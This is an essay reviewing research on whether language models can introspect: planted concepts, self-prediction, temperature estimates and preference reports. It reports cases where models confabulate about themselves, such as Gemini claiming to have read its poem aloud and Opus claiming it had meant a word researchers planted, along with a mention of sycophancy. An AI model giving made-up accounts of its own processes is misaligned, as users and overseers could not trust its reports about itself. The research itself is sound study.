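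These results suggest that what a report tracks depends on the question and the model. Opus 4.1 sometimes detects a planted concept and names it correctly. The smaller models in Zou's experiments can often locate a disturbance of the right kind. No model in these experiments reliably distinguishes a researcher's interference from other causes of the same unusual activity, so when a model says "injected", the word may come more from the prompt than from anything the model has detected.

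### Planted states and ordinary ones

A model might detect activity that doesn't belong yet be unable to report its usual activity, just as someone can notice a stone in her shoe without being able to say how the shoe normally presses on her foot.

The same test is hard to run on ordinary activity because the text that produces the activity usually reveals what the activity represents. Lindsey told Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while it wrote out an unrelated sentence. Activity along the direction for aquariums rose more than it did when he told the model not to think about them. This gave him a state he could measure without having planted it. But if he had asked the model what it was thinking about, it could have answered by repeating the instruction. Planting a concept removes the clue from the text, but it also puts the model in a state it would not otherwise be in.

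In another of his experiments, closer to ordinary activity, he showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer himself, for instance "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It usually answered, correctly, that the word was an accident. But when he planted "bread" in the activations for the sentence, before the answer, Opus 4.1 more often claimed that it had meant to say it. It also made up a reason, much as people did when they failed to notice a swapped photograph. Planting an unrelated word, or planting "bread" after the answer, didn't have this effect.

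The model's claim that it had meant to say "bread" was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. But the way he caused this mistake suggests how the model normally answers correctly. It seems to compare the word with its earlier activity, and to deny having meant the word if nothing in that activity led up to it. If so, a correct report in the trials where he planted nothing depended on an ordinary state of the model. Alternatively, the planted activity may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that the model accepted "bread" as a natural response without consulting anything like an earlier intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but this doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a person can copy a sentence word for word and still be reminded of bread.

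Even on the more favourable reading, the model may not be using the ability that the other experiments test. Planting "bread" before the answer worked best at a layer slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. Planting it two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at detecting planted thoughts, had no such effect. The model's success at detecting a planted concept is therefore little reason to trust it when it says which words it meant.

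## Language models asked about their own knowledge and preferences

If a language model reports which of two hotels it would choose, a researcher can check the report by offering it the choice. She doesn't have to plant anything in the model's activity, so the report is about a state the model would have been in anyway. But a correct report doesn't show that the model has a special way of finding out about itself, because someone who had watched it choose many hotels might have predicted the choice equally well.

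### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. A typical question asked a model for the second character of the reply it would give to a certain request. For example, if it would continue a list of animals with "wolf", the correct answer is "o".

The researchers fine-tuned the models, which means they trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples. One model learned to predict its own answers, and a second learned to predict the first model's answers from the same data. If those data contained everything relevant, an equally capable second model should have done about as well as the first on new questions. But Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while another model predicted them only 31.8 per cent of the time. For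 GPT-4o, the figures were 49.4 and 36.6 per cent. The models had no such advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, and they failed when the answers were long.

One reader of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a forum post about the study, suggested that the training might only have taught the models to ignore the words "suppose you were asked". A model would then work out its answer as usual and read off the second character. Another reader replied that simulating oneself is a valid way of learning about oneself. The reply seems right, since George found out whether he believed that Lisbon is west of Madrid by thinking about the map. A model that did the same would be reporting what it is disposed to say, and that disposition would cause the report. But the model wouldn't need to represent itself as having a disposition. This account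 would also explain the trouble with long answers, because the model would have to work out most of the answer before writing any of it.

### A twin for comparison

Suppose a woman can predict what she will order in a restaurant better than a stranger who has studied a hundred of her receipts. This could be because she has privileged access to her preferences, or because the stranger has different tastes that lead him to misread the receipts. Comparing her with her identical twin would be a fairer test, since the twin is more likely to share her tastes.

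Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to Binder and colleagues, who did not control for how similar the models were apart from their shared fine-tuning data. Song and colleagues studied 21 models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

They gave the models pairs of sentences in which one sentence was grammatical and the other wasn't, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure uses the probability that the model assigns to each sentence:

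Δ = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2).

If a model gives a probability of eight in a billion to the first sentence and one in a billion to the second, Δ is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. For the other measure, the researchers asked questions such as which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They correlated each model's answers with its own sentence probabilities and with those of every other model.

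The models were usually right about the grammar by either measure, so they seem to have understood the question. But their answers matched their own probabilities only loosely, with an average correlation that never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. Once the researchers accounted for this similarity, a model's answers had no advantage in predicting its own probabilities. The results were the same when the models chose between two words to continue a text, even when the text was nonsense and the models had no correct word to agree on.

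Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better. Their models also had no training in predicting themselves, unlike Binder's, so both results could be right. The question about grammar may not have asked for a self-report at all. A man who always says "between you and I" may know that "between you and me" is better English. If he says so, he is right about English and hasn't misdescribed how he talks. Similarly, a mismatch between a model's answer and its probabilities doesn't show that the model has misreported itself, though it does mean linguists can't treat such answers as a record of what the model would write.

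Whether models have privileged access is still in dispute. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that its results don't settle the question for models without fine-tuning. It does report a moderate overlap between the parts of a model that detect planted anomalies and the parts that help it report signals from its ordinary activity.

### Reading one's own temperature

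A system's self-report can depend on an internal state even if the system is no better than an outside observer at describing that state. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They give one example of a report that fails this definition and one that they think meets it.

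In the first example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included a claim to have read the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Other claims could be true if interpreted generously. The "choice" of a rhyme scheme, for example, might correspond to the way the first rhyme influenced later ones. But Comșa and Shanahan think the model was most probably imitating what people write about writing poems. If so, any true statements in the description were true by luck.

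Their second example concerns sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The software picks each token with a probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *s* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first about 88 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 66 per cent of the time at 1.5. Raising the temperature therefore makes less likely tokens appear more often.

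When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high setting, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and "quivering scents", and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

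However, the model learned about its temperature much as the woman at the mirror learned that she was angry. Its report therefore isn't introspective if introspection excludes observing one's own behaviour. It also fails Lindsey's test of internality. Comșa and Shanahan reply that on some theories, people also learn about their own minds by applying to themselves what they know about minds in general. They add that a model could go through the same steps in a hidden monologue.

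Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, compare the model to someone whose temperature an experimenter takes while he sleeps. When he wakes, he reads the thermometer and correctly says that he has a fever. The fever caused his report, but he hasn't introspected. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation.

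One study tested four newer models at temperatures from 0 to 2. It asked them to write a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a computer game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, the models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same instruction and sentence.

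This is a worse failure than a lack of privileged access, because the reports didn't track the temperature. Gemini's two correct answers about elephants may have depended on its temperature, but a request for a crazy sentence alone would probably have made it answer "high". Comșa and Shanahan chose their examples to clarify a concept and didn't claim to have measured accuracy. Still, a causal link between a state and a report does little to make the report reliable if other things can so easily produce the same report.

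Under the stricter definition, if someone invented a cheap and accurate hunger scanner, people would no longer count as introspecting their hunger, even though nothing about them had changed. Song and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't fit every intuition about extreme cases, and it works better as a measure of how useful a self-report is to others. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) instead distinguishes reports that depend on internal states outsiders can't reach from reports inferred from public evidence. That distinction is hard to apply to a model whose activations anyone can record, since outsiders can reach all its states with some effort. A report can also be correct without privileged access, as when a man learns from a thermometer that he has a fever and reports it.

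### A cause shared by choices and reports

A model might describe its preferences accurately because its descriptions and choices come from the same stored information, or because it happens to have learned both separately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looks for a way to distinguish these two explanations. It uses "introspection" only for self-reports that are both accurate and caused by what they describe.

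The researchers trained models to choose on behalf of fictitious characters. Prometheus, for example, might choose between two hotels that differ in noise, room size and three other features. Each character had five random preferences between −100 and 100, one for each feature, so the models couldn't guess them from common sense. To compare two options, the researchers put each feature on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied it by the character's preference and added up the results. Suppose Prometheus's preferences are −100 for noise and 40 for room size, and the hotels are otherwise alike. If hotel A is 0.5 higher on the noise scale and 0.75 higher on the size scale, its total is 20 lower than hotel B's (−100 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.75 = −20), so the model should choose hotel B.

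During training, the model saw only choices like this and never a statement of the preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how heavily it had weighted each feature, then compared its answers with the preferences they inferred from its choices. A report was therefore accurate if it matched what the model did, even when the model had not learned exactly what the researchers intended.

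A version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters learned to choose as intended long before it could accurately report its preferences. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between the preferences it acted on and the intended ones was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its actual preferences was only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller versions also learned to choose as intended, but their reports never became accurate. Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters tended to report the opposite of their preferences, which the researchers can't fully explain.

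The researchers suspected that the smaller models stored the preferences in layers that came too late for the processes that put preferences into words. They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model that couldn't describe its preferences after ordinary training. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

For their main test, the researchers trained 32 pairs of adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to a model while the rest of it stays unchanged. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was attached to the model saved after 1,000 steps and the other to the model saved after 3,000. All 64 chose well, but only those attached to the later model gave accurate reports.

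The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and how much to its reports. They compared these two profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the profiles are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. The test doesn't use the content of the reports, so it could work even if nobody could read them.

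The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is better evidence of a shared cause than the similarity scores alone, because they changed the model and observed the result.

The scores of the two groups overlap, so the test can't show whether a particular model's reports are grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", like the woman who rightly blames her bad mood on a sleepless night because that is what people usually blame. The groups also differed in how long the underlying model had trained, which might have affected the scores in some other way. When the researchers compared 100 characters within the earlier model, the scores correlated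 only weakly with the accuracy of its reports (about 0.2).

Whether the report is grounded also depends on what it describes. The model was asked how heavily it had weighted each feature "while making your decision", but it hadn't given a decision in that conversation. If its answer describes a stored preference that also guides its choices, the preference causes the report, so the report is grounded. If the answer describes a particular act of choosing, the preference may have caused both the choice and the report, and the report would then track the choice without being grounded in it.

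### Whose preference it is

When the model, playing Prometheus, reports that it cares most about quiet, "it" could refer to the trained network, this particular run of the network, or the character. The network may be running thousands of conversations at once, and it might rank room size first if asked to play Gregor Samsa. The report seems most likely to be true of how the network tends to choose when it plays Prometheus. Temperature, by contrast, is a setting of the software that picks tokens from the network's scores, so a report about temperature can be true only of the whole program.

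In *Missing the Subject*, Daria Zakharova argues that there is no one for such reports to be about, because introspection takes time and so requires a subject who persists through it. On the philosopher Derek Parfit's account, a person persists because her earlier and later mental states have the right causal connections, such as memories and lasting intentions. Following Jonathan Birch, Zakharova says that each step of a conversation with a model is a separate event, possibly in a different data centre, and that only the written record links these steps. She compares the model's self-descriptions to a fictional character's diary, which may read like introspection although the character doesn't exist. Comșa and Shanahan similarly note that one model could take over another's conversation and continue as if it had been there from the start. To reduce this problem, they had the model write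 its sentence and its report in a single response.

This objection is strongest for reports about the past, such as a model's claim that it meant to say a word several turns earlier. It is weaker for reports of a current state, which seem to require only that the same system has the state and makes the report. Zakharova grants that someone might think a subject could exist for only a moment and still introspect. Her objection also concerns whether the report is introspective, and a report can be wrong without being introspective. A fuel gauge, for example, can be wrong about the tank even though no subject is introspecting.

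Zakharova's next argument relies on Shoemaker's observation that a person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" A model that judges its temperature from a sentence could be judging another model's sentence. She therefore says that the question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" makes sense for a model. The second experiment by Song and colleagues supports her, since models judged their own sentences no better than other models judged those same sentences.

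If the model can misidentify whose temperature is high, then its report "my temperature is high" can be correct or incorrect. The report is false if the sentence came from a model with a higher temperature and the model's own temperature is low, just as the woman at the mirror would be wrong about herself if the angry face she saw was her sister's. Zakharova therefore gives a reason to deny that the model introspects, but also assumes that its report can be incorrect.

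It applies less clearly to Atkinson's models, which had no earlier choices of their own to read when they reported their preferences. The information came from their own parameters, so they couldn't have mistaken another model's choices for theirs. They could still have mixed up two characters and reported Gregor Samsa's preferences as Prometheus's.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Introspective Machines*, argue that language models may have genuine introspective abilities and may even be better at introspection than people. They reject five objections:

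- the training data provide no direct route to self-knowledge;
- a model's knowledge is fixed but mental states change;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs, distorts its self-reports;
- models themselves deny having inner experience;
- models only imitate language without understanding it.

These don't include the lack of a persisting subject or the risk of misidentification, so answering them would leave Zakharova's case largely intact. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that models could use their skill at finding patterns to develop better theories of mind than people have, and so introspect more reliably. But a good theory of mind would also help a model understand other models, so it wouldn't give the model privileged access. It can also mislead, as in the temperature experiments, where the models relied on the fact that strange sentences tend to come from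 high temperatures and so gave the wrong answer when someone had asked for a strange sentence.

### Taking a report back

Models readily produce sentences such as "I was wrong about that", but these may not show that a model has a conception of error, which Davidson argued a creature needs in order to have beliefs. People write such sentences so often that a model could have learned when they usually appear without ever using them to correct its reports about itself. Hampton's monkeys, by contrast, had no words for error but changed what they did when they were likely to be wrong.

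Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model again to change its behaviour. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time, so they had partly kept up with the change. But a car's navigation system also updates its reported position as the car moves, without marking the earlier position as a mistake. The model's earlier predictions may not have been mistakes either, since it was behaving differently when it made them.

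A better test could use Atkinson's set-up. Suppose a model says that Prometheus cares most about room size, although in other conversations it has nearly always chosen the quieter hotel for him. A researcher shows it a list of those choices and asks whether its report was right. In other trials, the list supports the report, but the researcher insists that the model is mistaken. A model that understands what would make its report wrong should withdraw it only in the first case, while one that has only learned to apologise when someone complains would withdraw it in both.

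The researcher should also check whether the model can tell a mistaken report from a changed preference. She could train it to prefer large rooms, then show it the choices it made before and after the training, along with its earlier report that it preferred quiet. That report was true when the model made it, so the correct answer is that its preference has changed, not that the report was wrong.

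A model that passed might only be reasoning about the list, as it could about anyone's choices. It could still have a conception of error, since people often discover mistakes about themselves from outside evidence. But the correction should affect more than the next sentence. For example, the model should become less confident in similar reports about other characters for the rest of the conversation. Researchers could also look for the internal activity that accompanies withdrawing a report and suppress it. If the model then stopped correcting its reports but could still write a story about someone who admits a mistake, this would suggest that the activity, and not just a familiar form of words, had guided the corrections.

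Atkinson's models never saw their choices when they made their reports, so the study couldn't test whether they would correct themselves. But if Burge is right about perception, a state can be incorrect even if the perceiver has no concept of error. A report of Prometheus's preferences might likewise be wrong even if the model that produced it could never recognise the mistake.

### Preferring quiet and enjoying it

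"I prefer quiet hotels" may be true of a model if stored information about noise guides its choices. "I enjoy the quiet" normally means that being somewhere quiet feels pleasant. Atkinson's method can provide evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't test the second. A model could report its preferences perfectly and feel nothing, or have feelings that its reports don't describe. Comșa and Shanahan similarly separate the processes that produce a self-report from any experience that accompanies them. They presume that Gemini's correct reports of its temperature involved no experience.

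Ethan Perez and Robert Long have suggested training models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, in the hope that the models will also become accurate about states that nobody can check, including conscious ones. Comșa and Shanahan object that this might produce a mysterious ability, with no way to trace the causal connection between the model's states and its reports about them. A model's accuracy about hotels also gives us little reason to believe what it says about enjoyment, especially when it has learned from people how to describe enjoying things.

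The causes and effects of pain can support a person's report of it partly because we already know that people feel pain. Suppose a model says "I feel anxious", and researchers find activity in the model that both makes it more cautious and causes it to say this. The report would be correct if it meant only that the model was in that cautious state, but if it meant that the model felt something, finding the activity wouldn't settle whether it was correct.
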